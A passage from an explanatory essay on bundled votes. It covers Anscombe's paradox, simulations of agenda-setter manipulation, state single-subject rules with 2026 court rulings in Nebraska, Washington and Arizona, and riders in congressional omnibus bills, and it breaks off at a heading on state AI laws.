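People who call the paradoxes rare and people who call them common may therefore be describing different events. The estimates also depend on what "random" means. When Gehrlein and colleagues treated every separable pattern of majority preferences as equally likely, the last figure in the table rose to 94 per cent. Diss and Merlin (2021), in *Evaluating Voting Systems with Probability Models*, accept that such models do not describe reality, but defend them as a way to compare procedures before anyone knows what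 the voters think.

### The rule of three-fourths

Random opinions tend to produce close votes, and close votes make reversals easier. Carl Wagner showed in 1983 that Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the winning side averages at least 75 per cent of the vote across all the clauses.

We can prove this by counting overruled opinions in two ways. If the paradox occurs, more than half of the voters lose on more than half of the clauses, so separate votes overrule more than a quarter of all opinions (half of a half). But if the winning side averages at least 75 per cent, separate votes overrule at most a quarter, so the paradox cannot occur. In the council's case, the winning side averages only 60 per cent, well below the level that would rule out the paradox.

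An average below the threshold does not guarantee the paradox, but a much lower threshold would not rule it out. Suppose 101 voters decide 101 clauses, and 51 of the voters each lose on 51 clauses while the other 50 never lose. If the losses are spread evenly across the clauses, each clause is decided by a comfortable majority of about 75 votes to 26, yet most voters lose on most clauses.

Baharav and colleagues proved a stronger version. If the winning side has at least 75 per cent on *every* clause, and voters agree on how much each clause matters, no other combination can beat the result of separate votes. Voters choosing between that result and a rival combination consider only the clauses on which the two differ. A majority for the rival would mean that Anscombe's paradox occurred on those clauses alone, which the 75 per cent majorities rule out.

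Anscombe's paradox also cannot occur if every two voters disagree on less than about 41 per cent of the issues, according to a proof by Laffond and Lainé cited in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2023). If the electorate fits a left–right line, separate votes produce a combination that no other can beat. To fit, the clauses must have an order, after rewording some as their opposites, in which each voter supports everything up to some point or everything from some point on. However, the opinions of just three voters on four clauses can break this pattern, so even a strongly partisan electorate may not fit it exactly.

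### Packages without a designer

Jones and colleagues examined packages that arise by chance and packages designed to defeat the majority. The voters in their model are sincere, have separable preferences and give every issue the same weight. In one version, opinions are coin tosses. In the other, each voter is a point in a square, each issue has a "yes" point and a "no" point, and voters choose whichever is closer, so voters near each other agree on most issues.

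On average, a vote on a random package does slightly more good than harm in both versions. With coin-toss opinions, *n* voters and *m* issues, the average score is 2/(π√(*nm*)), where 1 means that the result satisfies every opinion and −1 that it satisfies none. Suppose 101 voters decide 101 issues. The winning side on the package typically has about eight more voters than the losing side. Each of these extra voters agrees with the result on about eight more issues than they disagree with. The other voters' agreements and disagreements cancel out, so the package satisfies about 64 more opinions than it overrules, out of 10,201.

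Separate votes do much better. On each issue, the winning side would have about eight more voters than the losing side, so over 101 issues there would be about 810 more satisfied opinions than unsatisfied ones. Separate votes therefore satisfy about 54 per cent of opinions, while the package satisfies 50.3 per cent, slightly more than a coin toss would. The package does better when opinions lean the same way. If there are thousands of voters and every opinion has a 60 per cent chance of being favourable, both methods will almost certainly pass all 101 issues and satisfy about 60 per cent of opinions.

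Splitting a package at random also helps on average. Dividing it into *k* packages raises the score by a factor of about √*k*, so four packages score about twice as high as one. But when Jones and colleagues split random packages in two, both parts got the opposite result from the whole in 3.3 per cent of cases with 11 voters and 11 issues, and in 8.6 per cent with 1,001 of each. These estimates are rough, with standard deviations of 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. They also compare the two parts with the whole package, not with separate votes, so a complete reversal may bring the result closer to what the majority wants on each issue.

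The size of the vote on a package is a surprisingly poor guide to support for its clauses. In one constructed example, seven voters unanimously reject a package of nine clauses, although seven of the clauses would each pass by 4 to 3. Each voter likes four clauses and dislikes five. Two clauses have no supporters, and the remaining opposition is spread evenly over the other seven, much as a party drawing electoral districts can spread its opponents' voters too thinly to win.

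A package made up only of popular clauses can still fail. In another example, with 13 voters, a package of 11 popular clauses fails by 2 votes to 11, while a package of 10 unpopular clauses passes by 10 to 3.

### A hostile agenda setter

Jones and colleagues then imagined an agenda setter who wants the minority side to win on every issue and who must put each issue into a package but can choose the packages freely. With 13 issues and opinions set by coin toss, the agenda setter could almost always defeat the majority on more than two thirds of the issues. In the most extreme case, the majority lost on 12 of the 13.

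Real opinions have more structure, so the researchers repeated the test with the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters. They chose 11 questions on topics such as immigration, assault-style weapons, health spending and a universal basic income. From the respondents they drew 1,000 imaginary committees, each with 10 Democrats, 10 Republicans and 11 others, and searched for the way of dividing the issues that would do the most damage to the majority.

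In all 1,000 committees, there was some way to divide the 11 issues into packages so that more of them were decided against the majority than with it. The agenda setter could usually win seven or eight issues. In the worst case, the agenda setter won ten, and the majority got its way only on free trade agreements.

These figures are worst cases. Eleven issues can be divided into packages in 678,570 ways, and for each committee the test reports only the worst division, the one a determined opponent would choose. In the simulations with random opinions, the vast majority of divisions gave outcomes that matched the majority's view on most issues.

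The agenda setter in the test also has perfect information, which makes manipulation look easier than it is. In the nine-clause example, every voter rejects the package by a margin of one clause, so a single wrong guess about a voter's opinions could change that vote. A committee chair may know colleagues' opinions almost perfectly, but someone drafting a referendum for millions of people has only polls. The imaginary committees also cannot change the packages, and the scheme would fail under Kadane's automatic division.

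Sincere voting helps the agenda setter too. Nobody gains by voting alone against a package they like, but members who noticed the scheme could agree to reject packages together or trade votes. The researchers also dropped the four questions, out of 15 available, that had the most agreement, such as background checks for gun buyers, to keep the search manageable. This probably raised the share of issues the agenda setter could win, since large majorities are harder to overturn.

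Assuming equal weights probably understates how many verdicts a fully informed agenda setter could overturn. If issues differ in importance, the agenda setter can also pass a pair such as the bridge and the school on the votes of two minorities. But the assumption overstates the harm, because the test counts every reversal as a defeat for the majority, even though some would be good compromises.

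The committees differ from the public mainly because they exclude people who gave neutral answers. The model can't represent people without an opinion, so the researchers removed everyone who was neutral on any of the 11 issues, which reduced the sample from 8,280 people to 844. Removing them probably made manipulation look harder, because someone who wants one clause and has no view on another will accept both. People with an opinion on every issue may also follow a party line more consistently, which would leave the agenda setter fewer unusual combinations of views to exploit.

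The study is good evidence that a well-informed, unconstrained agenda setter is dangerous, but weak evidence about existing laws. Jones and colleagues infer that a high proportion of existing laws would lack majority support if legislators voted on each part separately, but their results show only that this is possible. To know how often it happens, we would need to know what legislators think of the parts and how the packages came about.

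### How close a successful package can stay to the majority

A package that takes the majority's position on every clause might still lose as a whole, so a group could look for the smallest change that would let it pass. *The Price of Majority Support* (Fritsch and Wattenhofer, 2022) first measured how large that change might have to be. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer extended the result and showed how to find a suitable compromise efficiently.

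Suppose a board must answer 11 yes-or-no questions and then approve the whole list of answers. Members support a list if they agree with more than half of its answers, including the noes. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer proved that some list always agrees with the majority on at least six of the 11 questions and has at least as many supporters as opponents. In general, the board can always keep more than half of the majority's answers.

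Part of the proof is simple. If a list has more opponents than supporters, the list with every answer reversed has more supporters than opponents. So if the board takes any list that agrees with the majority on six questions, either that list or its opposite survives, and the opposite agrees with the majority on the other five. Guaranteeing agreement on six rather than five requires a longer argument.

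With 11 questions, no general guarantee can do better than six answers that match the majority's. For example, ten of 21 members might want yes on everything, while the other 11 each want yes on a different single question. Every question then has a majority of 11 to 10 for yes, but the list of 11 yeses fails by 10 to 11. At least five answers must change to no before the list passes. With five changed, it passes by 16 to 5, because the ten members who want yes on everything and the six whose single question is still a yes each agree with six of the 11 answers. A particular board may have a closer compromise, but no known method can always determine this quickly.

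This guarantee suits a choice between two complete programmes better than a vote on whether to change the status quo. Suppose the board votes on the six remaining proposals as an ordinary package. The noes are no longer part of the comparison, and each of the 11 members wants at most one of the six. The package fails by 10 to 11, as would any package of three or more of the proposals.

Baharav and colleagues found that the guarantee still holds when some issues matter more than others, provided all voters agree on the weights. Some list then survives and agrees with the majority on more than half of the total weight. If voters weight the issues differently, the guarantee can fail badly. Suppose five voters are deciding two issues, A and B, and all of them want B. Two voters want A and each give it 95 per cent of their weight, while the other three oppose A and each give it 60 per cent. Counted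 by weight, opinion on A is 1.9 to 1.8 in favour. But A matters more than B to all three opponents, so they vote down any list that includes it. Every surviving list therefore goes against the weighted majority on A, an issue that carries 74 per cent of the average voter's weight.

In this example, however, an ordinary vote would reject A by 3 to 2, and the result of separate votes would survive. The conflict here, between counting people and counting how much they care, is worst when one issue dominates. If no issue carries more than 10 per cent of the weight on average, some list survives while departing from the weighted majority on at most 55 per cent of it. The rule of three-fourths still excludes Anscombe's paradox when voters have different weights, provided the 75 per cent is a weighted average.

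### The missing data

Kelly observed in 1989 that real votes almost never provide enough information to tell whether a paradox occurred. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same people what they think of a real package and each of its clauses, how much each clause matters to them, and whether their opinion on one clause depends on another. The packages would have to be a fair sample, since a collection of notorious cases would make reversals look common.

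Existing records supply only part of the data needed to measure how often a package reverses the verdict on its parts. The Los Angeles ballots from 1990 show how each person voted on 28 separate propositions, so researchers could calculate how hypothetical packages would have fared if every proposition mattered equally. But those people were never asked to vote on a package. Roll calls on omnibus bills show which legislators accepted the package, but not what they thought of its clauses.

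## Can courts tell one subject from two? Single-subject rules in the American states

Nobody has the data to say how often voting on a package gives a different result from voting on its parts, but most American states decided long ago to restrict packages anyway. In *The Single-Subject Rule*, the law professor Richard Briffault (2019) counts 43 states whose constitutions contain the rule in some form. To find a violation, a court only has to find that a law covers more than one subject, not that any part of it would have lost a separate vote, so the outcome depends on what counts as a subject.

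### From a royal instruction to the ballot

Scholars trace the single-subject rule to a law of the Roman Republic, and in 1702 Queen Anne instructed the governor of colonial New Jersey not to allow unrelated matters in one act. The first state constitutions had no such rule. But by the early nineteenth century, many people were angry with their legislatures for passing important and sometimes corrupt measures at the last minute, often inside omnibus bills. In 1818 Illinois required that bills paying officials' salaries deal with nothing else, and in 1843 Michigan limited each borrowing law to a single object.

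New Jersey adopted the first general rule a year later. Its constitution of 1844 required every law to "embrace but one object" and to express that object in its title. The clause's stated purpose was to avoid the "improper influences" that come from mixing things with no proper relation to each other. Every state that has joined the Union since has some version of the rule. A few states apply it only to spending bills or to local laws, while a few others exempt spending bills.

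Courts usually say the rule exists to prevent logrolls and riders, and to help legislators and the public understand what is in a bill. Less often, they add that it protects the governor's veto. They do not always distinguish logrolls from riders. In *Climate Solutions, et al. v. State of Washington, et al*, described below, Chief Justice Debra Stephens (2026) defines logrolling as attaching unpopular provisions to popular but unrelated ones, which is closer to a rider.

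Of the 24 states that let citizens propose laws by initiative, 18 apply a single-subject rule to those proposals too. Related rules also limit what sponsors can do. Washington's constitution requires a bill's title to express its subject, and requires a law that amends existing sections to set them out in full. Many states also have a separate-amendment rule, which entitles voters to decide on each constitutional change separately. Nebraska has such a rule for amendments that its legislature proposes. In 2014, the state's supreme court applied the same test to one of those amendments that it uses for initiatives, according to a case summary by Midpage.

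The remedy for a measure that breaks the rule depends partly on when the court decides. Before the vote, judges can keep it off the ballot, and the sponsors have to start again. After the vote, judges can strike down the whole law or *sever* it, cutting out some provisions and leaving the rest in force. Severing works best when a law has one obvious main subject and a minor, unrelated clause. If it has several subjects of similar importance, judges have no neutral way to choose which one to keep. Striking down the whole law avoids that choice but removes any part that most voters wanted.

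### Two tests and one petition

A petition from Nebraska shows how much the result depends on the test. Its sponsors, a campaign called Respect Nebraska Voters, wanted to stop legislators from undoing laws that voters had approved, such as increases in the minimum wage. Wendling (2026), in *Evnen rules Respect Nebraska Voters petition violates single-subject requirement*, lists the four changes that its opponents identified:

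- Legislators would need 40 of 49 votes, instead of 33, to amend or repeal a law that voters had approved since 2004.
- They would need the same 40 votes to pass any new law affecting the initiative and referendum process.
- A law changing that process would have to serve a compelling state interest by the least restrictive means.
- The legislature could not pass any law that burdened the right to petition.

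California's courts ask whether the parts of an initiative are *reasonably germane* to a common theme or purpose. The Nebraska petition would easily pass this test, which does not require the parts to depend on one another. The official summary published by the Nebraska Secretary of State puts the changes in one sentence under the aim of protecting the people's initiative and referendum powers, and every part serves that aim.

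Florida's supreme court is stricter with initiatives that amend the constitution. It looks for a "logical and natural oneness of purpose", and is less likely to find it in a measure that substantially alters the work of more than one branch of government. The first change protects laws on any topic, from wages to gambling, after they have passed, while the others protect the process by which citizens propose laws. The third would also set how strictly judges review the legislature's rules on petitions, so it affects the courts as well as the legislature. A Florida judge could still conclude that the changes form one plan, but the petition would be at serious risk of failing the test.

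The two tests give different results because "reasonably germane" lets a sponsor choose the theme, and a broad enough theme will cover almost anything. Under "oneness of purpose," a court must judge whether the parts fit together closely enough to form a single plan. Neither test takes account of what voters think, unlike Cooter and Gilbert's, which is based on whether people's opinions on one part depend on whether another passes.

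### Nebraska keeps the petition off the ballot

Nebraska's test falls somewhere between these two. The parts of an initiative must have a "natural and necessary connection" with each other and all belong to one general subject. Machaela Cavanaugh, a Democratic state senator, and Curt Friesen, a Republican former senator, objected that the petition failed this test. Their lawyer, Andrew La Grone, argued that the power to change a minimum wage law has nothing to do with the power to regulate petitions. He called the combination "classic logrolling", because people who wanted to protect the wage law might oppose limits on the legislature's power to punish petition fraud.

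Secretary of State Bob Evnen agreed with the objectors on 31 August 2026. *Nebraska Supreme Court Issues Two Rulings Affecting November Ballot* (Vail 2026) reports that the state's supreme court upheld his decision 6 to 1 on 10 September, with Justice Jonathan Papik dissenting. The majority found at least two subjects in the petition: the higher threshold for changing voter-approved laws and the restrictions on regulating the initiative process. The sponsors had submitted more than 186,500 signatures and needed about 126,000 valid ones. But Evnen had to finalise the ballot the day after the ruling, so they had no time to split the petition and try again, and Nebraskans did not vote on it in November.

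La Grone shows that people could disagree about the parts, which is not enough to make them separate subjects under Cooter and Gilbert's test. But most voters' opinions on one part probably do not depend on the other. A voter does not need to know how the legislature may regulate signature collectors to decide whether 40 senators should have to agree before it rewrites a wage law. The majority's result therefore looks right under that test, although only a poll could confirm it.

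The Nebraska Supreme Court's earlier decisions are harder to reconcile. In 2020 it voted 5 to 2 to remove a medical cannabis initiative from the ballot, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court Strikes Medical Marijaua Initiative From Fall Election Ballot*. The same day, it voted 4 to 3 to order gambling initiatives onto that ballot, according to a statement by the Nebraska Secretary of State. In 2024 opponents argued that an initiative to protect abortion until viability, and after that point if the woman's health was at risk, had several subjects. The court disagreed, calling these "facets of the singular subject", as quoted in Lexington Clipper-Herald's *Nebraska Supreme Court keeps two abortion questions, scholarship repeal on ballot*. JURIST's *Nebraska Supreme Court approves competing abortion ballots* (2024) reported that the ruling was unanimous and that a competing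 initiative to restrict abortion also stayed on the ballot.

The parts of the abortion initiative were more closely related than those of the 2026 petition, since they all defined the scope of one right. But the sponsors of the 2026 petition could have called the higher threshold and the limits on petition laws two facets of the right to make laws by initiative. Calling provisions "facets" therefore states the court's conclusion without explaining how to reach it.

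### Washington counts four subjects

Washington's case concerned a law that voters had already passed. The state's homebuilders drafted Initiative 2066 to stop the state from moving away from natural gas. Voters approved it in November 2024 with 51.7 per cent of the vote, according to the challengers' law firm, Pacifica Law Group (2026). The 21-page initiative required local governments and utilities to ensure access to gas, and prevented the state building council from discouraging gas in its codes. It also limited what local authorities could do about gas when they regulated air pollution, and repealed parts of the state's Decarbonization Act. One of those parts was a severability clause, which is meant to keep the rest of an act in force if a court strikes down a section.

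A trial judge, Sandra Widlan, struck the initiative down in March 2025. Ballotpedia's *Court strikes down Washington Initiative 2066, related to natural gas* (2025) quotes her as finding it so broad that it was hard to say "with any precision what the general topic is". She also ruled that the title did not express the initiative's subjects and that the text did not set out in full the laws it changed. On 17 September 2026 the state's supreme court agreed that the whole initiative was invalid, but relied only on the single-subject rule.

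The six justices in the majority found four subjects, which the Climate Litigation Database's *Climate Solutions v. State* summarises as access to gas across the state, local authority over air quality, the building codes, and the repeal of the severability clause. The majority thought these provisions had substantially different regulatory effects, and rejected the defence that the initiative was omnibus legislation, which may combine different provisions to deal with one problem comprehensively.

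Three dissenting justices considered the rule a "low bar" and thought all but one of the provisions related to protecting consumers' access to natural gas. They would have upheld the initiative but struck that provision, along with three sections that changed existing laws without saying so. The homebuilders' association had made a similar argument in BIAW's *Washington Supreme Court accepts direct review of I-2066 case* (2025), saying it had written the initiative with the "singular goal" of preserving natural gas as an energy choice.

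The dissenters have a good argument. A right to a gas supply is of little use to someone whose new house may not have a gas boiler, so opinions on access probably depended on the building codes for many voters. Under Cooter and Gilbert's test, those two subjects might have stayed together. The severability clause fits much less well, because a voter could want access to gas without caring what happens to the rest of the Decarbonization Act if a court strikes down part of it.

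The majority refused to sever any part of the initiative. According to OPB's *Natural gas initiative ruled unconstitutional by Washington state Supreme Court* (2026), they wrote that it was "impossible" to know which of the four subjects, "if any", would have won a majority alone. Arithmetic supports them. If voters judged the subjects separately, every yes voter must have liked at least one, and every no voter must have disliked at least one. Average support for a subject could therefore have been as low as 13 per cent, if each yes voter liked only one subject and the no voters liked none, or as high as 88 per cent, if the yes voters liked all four and each no voter disliked only one.

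So the vote could not show whether the initiative contained a rider, a logroll or four popular proposals. The challengers said it contained a rider. One of their lawyers, Kai Smith, told reporters that the sponsors had attached unpopular provisions to a seemingly popular one, but the majority opinion does not settle whether they had. The majority's uncertainty about which parts voters supported explains why the court struck down all four subjects once it had decided that there were four. It cannot be the reason the court counted four, because a yes-or-no vote hides opinions on the parts of any law, including one that every judge would call a single subject.

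The decision may also affect the legislature. Greg Lane of the homebuilders' association said that many existing laws were now in doubt because the legislature must meet the same standard. He is right that the constitution holds bills and initiatives to the same rule, as Stephens explains in the majority opinion. How many laws are at risk depends on whether the court is as willing to divide bills by regulatory effect as it is to divide initiatives.

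### Arizona lets a package through

Arizona's Proposition 144 would change the state constitution's election rules on voter identification, citizenship, ballot counting and foreign spending (Fischer 2026, *Arizona judge rejects challenge to bundled election measure*). Opponents argued that these were separate amendments. A trial judge ruled against them in July 2026, and they appealed. In August the state's supreme court also rejected the claim that the measure improperly combined its provisions (Fischer, *Court rules proposed election-law changes can go to Arizona voters*). The measure could go before voters in November as a single question.

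Since *Kerby v. Luhrs* (1934), Arizona's courts have asked whether the parts of an amendment form a workable whole that should logically stand or fall together. Proposition 144 seems to meet a common-topic standard better than it meets this one. A state can ban foreign spending on its elections whether or not it changes how voters identify themselves, and many people could judge one measure without knowing whether the other would pass. If the Washington majority had applied its idea of substantially different regulatory effects, it could have found several subjects in the proposition.

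Arizona's rule still has some force. In the same week in July as the first ruling on Proposition 144, another trial judge removed Proposition 143 from the ballot. *Judge says anti-union ballot item unconstitutional* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes Proposition 143 as a Republican-backed measure aimed at public employee unions. The judge found that it combined unrelated issues, according to *Judge strikes measure targeting unions from Arizona ballot* (Fischer, 2026). Both measures are easy to label, Proposition 144 as "elections" and Proposition 143 as "public employee unions", so a label alone cannot explain why only Proposition 144 survived its first hearing.

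### Do judges follow the rule or their politics?

If judges can describe the same text as one subject or four, they may choose the description that suits their politics. Matsusaka and Hasen tested this in *Aggressive Enforcement of the Single Subject Rule* (2010), using appellate judges' votes in challenges to initiatives. They found that judges were more likely to uphold initiatives they could be expected to agree with, and that political preference mattered more in states where courts enforced the rule aggressively.

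Part of that pattern arises because judges' votes hardly vary when a court upholds nearly everything, which leaves little for politics to explain. Briffault cites rulings that counted two violations in 139 years in Maryland and five in 148 years in Minnesota. Judges in those states may have had strong views about the challenged laws, but they almost never acted on them by finding two subjects. The pattern is still a serious objection to strict enforcement, because a court that strikes down more measures gives its judges more chances to favour their own side.

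The main counter-evidence comes from Gilbert's *Does Law Matter?* (2011), which found that both the legal question and judges' ideology influenced their votes in single-subject cases. The two studies are compatible, because judges may respond to how many subjects a measure has and still give the benefit of the doubt to measures they like. The clearest cases would then come out the same way whichever judges decided them, and politics would matter most in the close ones. That would help sponsors who write narrow measures, but not much in a case like Initiative 2066, where the justices split 6 to 3.

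The Nebraska cases give a small reason to doubt that every vote is political. Papik dissented when the court removed the cannabis initiative in 2020 (Kiowa County Press, *Nebraska Supreme Court upholds validity of state medical cannabis laws*) and again when it removed the petition in 2026. Those measures dealt with very different matters, so Papik may read the rule more generously than most of the court. Also, politicians of both parties brought the 2026 challenge. But two dissents are far too few to show whether Papik's votes reflected a view of the law or of the measures. To find out, researchers would need to compare how the same judges treat similar packages from opposite political sides.

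### Can "subject" have a fixed meaning?

Briffault argues that the problem is the word "subject" itself. Michigan's supreme court remarked that almost any statute could be divided into several bills. Pennsylvania's had observed a century earlier that any two subjects can be treated as one if they are viewed broadly enough. Both remarks are true, and the constitution doesn't specify how broadly to describe a law, so a judge can reach either result by choosing the description. Initiative 2066, for example, can be described as covering energy, more narrowly as covering access to gas, or more narrowly still as covering building codes, air quality and legal drafting.

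Briffault writes that the result has usually depended on how far judges think they should defer to the legislature, or on whether they see a combination of topics as a deliberate breach of proper lawmaking. For most of the rule's history, judges deferred. A 1958 study called the rule a "weak and undependable arrow" for anyone challenging a law. Courts have found more violations in recent decades, and the rule was at issue in 102 cases in 2016 alone, but the decisions remain hard to predict.

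Many scholars reply that courts should stop trying to define a subject and ask instead whether a law defeats the purposes of the rule. Gilbert's proposal to allow logrolls and strike down riders is one example, and Cooter and Gilbert's test for initiatives is another. Briffault objects that it is often difficult to tell whether a clause is a rider or part of a logroll, as in Gilbert's example of the committee that might have withheld a popular bill. He adds that it is far from clear that either practice does as much harm as reformers assume, and that strict enforcement could break up the compromises that difficult but important laws need.

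Those objections are stronger for legislatures, whose members can bargain, than for initiatives, whose voters cannot. Briffault says that initiatives raise distinctive issues and largely leaves them aside. His point about the word "subject" applies equally to both, but it does not show that the rule is meaningless. Hardly anyone would say that renaming a town square and building a tram line are one subject in any useful sense. A rule can have clear cases at each end and a wide disputed area in between, and the important question is how many real laws fall in that area.

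The proposed reforms follow from these disagreements. Those who think packages do serious harm want to extend the rule, and the legal scholars Brannon Denning and Brooks Smith have argued for an amendment that would apply a single-subject rule to Congress. Cooter and Gilbert would keep the rule for initiatives but replace judges' sense of what is related with evidence about voters. Hasen and Matsusaka want courts to enforce the rule with restraint, which also fits Briffault's warnings about legislation. Marshfield wants courts to consider dividing an initiative instead of discarding it.

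Dividing the Nebraska petition would have worked fairly well, because the majority had already identified two parts that could stand alone. Voters could have answered one question about changing voter-approved laws and another about regulating petitions. Division would still have faced obstacles, because people had signed a petition for both parts together and the court ruled one day before the ballot deadline. Reviewing petitions before sponsors collect signatures would make division easier and save sponsors the cost of a failed campaign.

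### Does the rule change which laws pass?

Sponsors may respond to the rule by splitting a package and passing the same proposals separately. The rule would then neither keep out laws that most people oppose, as its supporters think it does, nor block useful bargains, as its critics think. The Nebraska cannabis campaign did something like this after the court rejected its initiative in 2020. Supporters divided the proposal, and in 2024 voters approved both the legalisation and the regulation of medical cannabis. The state's supreme court later upheld the laws, so the rule delayed the change by four years but did not prevent it. Evnen mentioned this example when he ruled against the 2026 petition, according to 3 News Now's *Nebraska Supreme Court to decide fate of Respect Nebraska Voters initiative*.

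One case shows little about the general effect, especially as opinion on cannabis may have changed in those four years. Researchers could follow every package that courts reject and record what happens to its parts. If the parts usually return and pass, the rule mostly adds delay and expense. If some return and fail, the rule has changed the law, and surveys could help show whether it stopped a rider or broke up a good bargain. Cases where the sponsors give up are the hardest to interpret, because the sponsors may have run out of money or known that the parts could not win.

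A study of rejected packages would also miss laws that the rule shapes before anyone goes to court. Respect Nebraska Voters said that the petition had been carefully drafted and reviewed to comply with the rule, and other sponsors presumably drop clauses for the same reason. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing the content of laws before and after a state adopts the rule or starts to enforce it more strictly. The nineteenth-century adoptions look promising because they happened at different times, but states were also limiting their own spending and borrowing in those decades, which might explain a fall in wasteful projects.

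The most direct evidence would come from surveys before a vote. Researchers could show a random half of voters the whole package and ask the other half about each part, including whether their answer would change if another part failed. For Initiative 2066, such a survey could have estimated support for each of the four subjects and shown whether voters saw access to gas and the building codes as one question. Repeating the survey across many measures, including unchallenged ones, would show how often the packages that courts reject would have lost in separate votes, and whether the packages they allow would have lost less often.

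## What omnibus bills and riders carry through legislatures

The US Constitution has no single-subject rule, so courts cannot strike down an act of Congress for covering too many matters. Congress regularly passes bills that combine a year's spending with dozens of other laws. Splitting these bills would do more harm if they mostly contain bargains than if they mostly contain riders. Many clauses may be neither, because they would pass on their own but Congress runs out of time to vote on them separately.

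### How a must-pass bill works

A must-pass bill is one whose failure would do so much harm that few legislators dare to vote against it. Congress must fund the government every year or shut down many of its services. It is supposed to pass 12 separate spending bills, but it sometimes combines the unfinished ones into an omnibus near the end of a session (Congressional Research Service, 2015). *Just How Unorthodox?* (Reynolds and Hanson, 2023) describes such packages as the standard way to pass spending bills. The other main must-pass bill is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill.

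Suppose a shutdown would leave each member 10 units worse off, and the leaders want to add clauses to the funding bill that would each leave most members 4 units worse off. Those members will vote for a bill with two such clauses, because losing 8 is better than losing 10, but not for a bill with three. The worse the consequences of failure, the more unwanted clauses a bill can carry. This works only if other members can't amend the bill. If they could vote on each clause, they would remove both and still keep the government open.

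The leaders' power is limited because a shutdown would hurt them too. Members who object strongly enough to a clause can threaten to vote against the bill unless the leaders remove it, and the leaders must then decide whether keeping it is worth risking a shutdown.

Some clauses also pass because members don't know about them. Krutz (2001), in *Hitching a Ride*, argues that members pay attention to a large bill's main purpose and seldom know its details. Senator John McCain said that members could not review the 1998 omnibus budget bill until the day before the final vote. When a reporter asked Senator Robert Byrd whether he knew what was in it, he replied, "Only God knows what's in this monstrosity." A House rule is meant to give members 72 hours to read a bill, but *9 Things You Need to Know About the $1.4 Trillion Fiscal Year*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, complains that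 leaders enforce such rules selectively.

### How a clause gets in or out

A clause can enter or leave a bill at several points:

1. **Committee.** Members draft the text and vote on changes. Leaders sometimes skip this stage, as they did in the Senate with a large drugs bill in 1988.
2. **The House floor.** Leaders can combine several bills and ask the House to adopt a closed rule, which bars amendments. Members then vote on the whole text.
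3. **The Senate floor.** Senators can move to strike out a clause, although leaders can often prevent such votes on ordinary bills.
4. **Negotiations between the chambers.** Negotiators agree on a common text, which each chamber usually has to accept or reject whole.
5. **The president's desk.** The president signs or vetoes the entire bill.

The fourth stage gives ordinary members the least control. *Tricameral Legislating* (Grossman, 2006) describes how conference committees, which reconcile the two chambers' versions, increasingly added provisions that neither chamber had passed and removed ones that both had. Some clauses get in by accident. The omnibus spending bill of 2004 would have let certain congressional staff see individual tax returns without facing criminal penalties for revealing them. According to Roll Call's *When Congress Acts In the Dark of Night, Everyone Loses* (2004),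 apparently nobody had intended this, and the Senate held up the bill until the clause was removed.

The Senate has a stricter filter for *budget reconciliation* bills, which change taxes and spending. Legislators try to attach other policies to these bills because they need only a simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a clause that has no effect on the budget, or only an effect incidental to its real purpose. If the chair upholds the objection, the clause is removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it, and the rest of the bill stays. The rule doesn't limit a bill to one subject, since farm subsidies and army pay both affect the budget. Drafters can also sometimes save a policy by attaching money to it.

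Reconciliation bills also give senators an unusual chance to split a package. After limited debate, they can offer amendments one after another, including motions to strike, and a simple majority can usually decide each one.

### Which bills hitch a ride

Krutz compiled 1,180 major bills that Congress considered between 1949 and 1994. He classed a bill as omnibus if it was unusually long and covered at least three major policy areas or ten narrower topics. 242 bills met this definition, and more than 98 per cent of them became law. Omnibus bills received about 15 per cent of a leading congressional yearbook's coverage of major bills up to 1980, and 39 per cent from 1981 to 1994.

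Krutz then followed 3,190 bills that Congress seriously considered from 1979 to 1994. Leaders attached 511 of them, or 16 per cent, to omnibus bills. Of the attached bills, 98 per cent became law, compared with 28 per cent of the rest. About two in five of the bills that became law therefore did so as attachments. The gap in success rates does not measure how much attachment helped, because leaders chose which bills to attach and some of those would have passed anyway.

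The table gives Krutz's estimates for a bill that would otherwise have had an even chance of attachment. "Unusually" means one standard deviation above the average.

| Feature of the bill | Change in the chance of attachment (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The president opposed it | +39 |
| It was one of the regular spending bills | +39 |
| Its subject was spread across unusually many committees | +36 |
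| It faced opposition in Congress | +30 |
| It was on the majority party's agenda | +27 |
| It was the president's own proposal | +24 |
| It brought benefits to particular districts | +23 |
| A member of the majority party sponsored it | +19 |
| It was unusually prominent | −44 |

The majority party benefits most clearly, since leaders favour its agenda and its members' bills. Presidents get some of their own proposals included in return for accepting others they dislike. Krutz compared 87 omnibus bills with 263 other major bills and judged that Congress had dominated the making of 21 per cent of the omnibus bills and 10 per cent of the others. The president had dominated 9 per cent of the omnibus bills and 26 per cent of the others. Congress and the president shared the work on most bills of both kinds.

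Krutz counted a bill as opposed if the yearbook described opposition to it in Congress, even from a minority, so his finding about opposition does not establish that large bills mostly carry riders. In one of his examples, from 1981, leaders put money for international development banks into a budget bill because it might not have passed alone. That looks like a rider unless somebody traded votes for it. In another, from a few years later, both chambers wanted to renew the Small Business Administration, which President Reagan wanted to abolish, so they put the renewal into an omnibus bill to get it past him.

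An airport programme in 1982 was controversial and also needed the cooperation of nine committees. Senate leaders avoided both difficulties by attaching it to a tax bill. The large effect of committee overlap in the table suggests that many attachments were hard to get through Congress because they needed several committees to cooperate, however much support they had.

Krutz concludes that omnibus bills help Congress adapt to a crowded agenda, and points to the wide margins by which they pass as a sign that most members get something from them. The omnibus trade act of 1988, for example, passed by 376 to 45 in the House and 85 to 11 in the Senate. Such votes are consistent with a bargain that benefits most members, but a popular bill with several unpopular riders could pass by the same margins.

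Later research gives more support to the defenders of large bills. Reynolds and Hanson used interviews and bill texts to study non-spending laws added to spending packages, such as health benefits for miners and a land exchange in Alaska in 2017. They found that ordinary members could get their proposals considered, that the committees responsible for each subject still acted as gatekeepers, and that the process was bipartisan. They also cite a 2020 study by Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson, who found that bills often become law inside other bills. Counting these "hitchhikers" increases the number of members with at least one legislative success.

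Many attachments therefore seem to be modest proposals with bipartisan support. How much harm riders do is still unclear, because a single rider can matter more than a hundred land exchanges.

### The attempts to bar state AI laws

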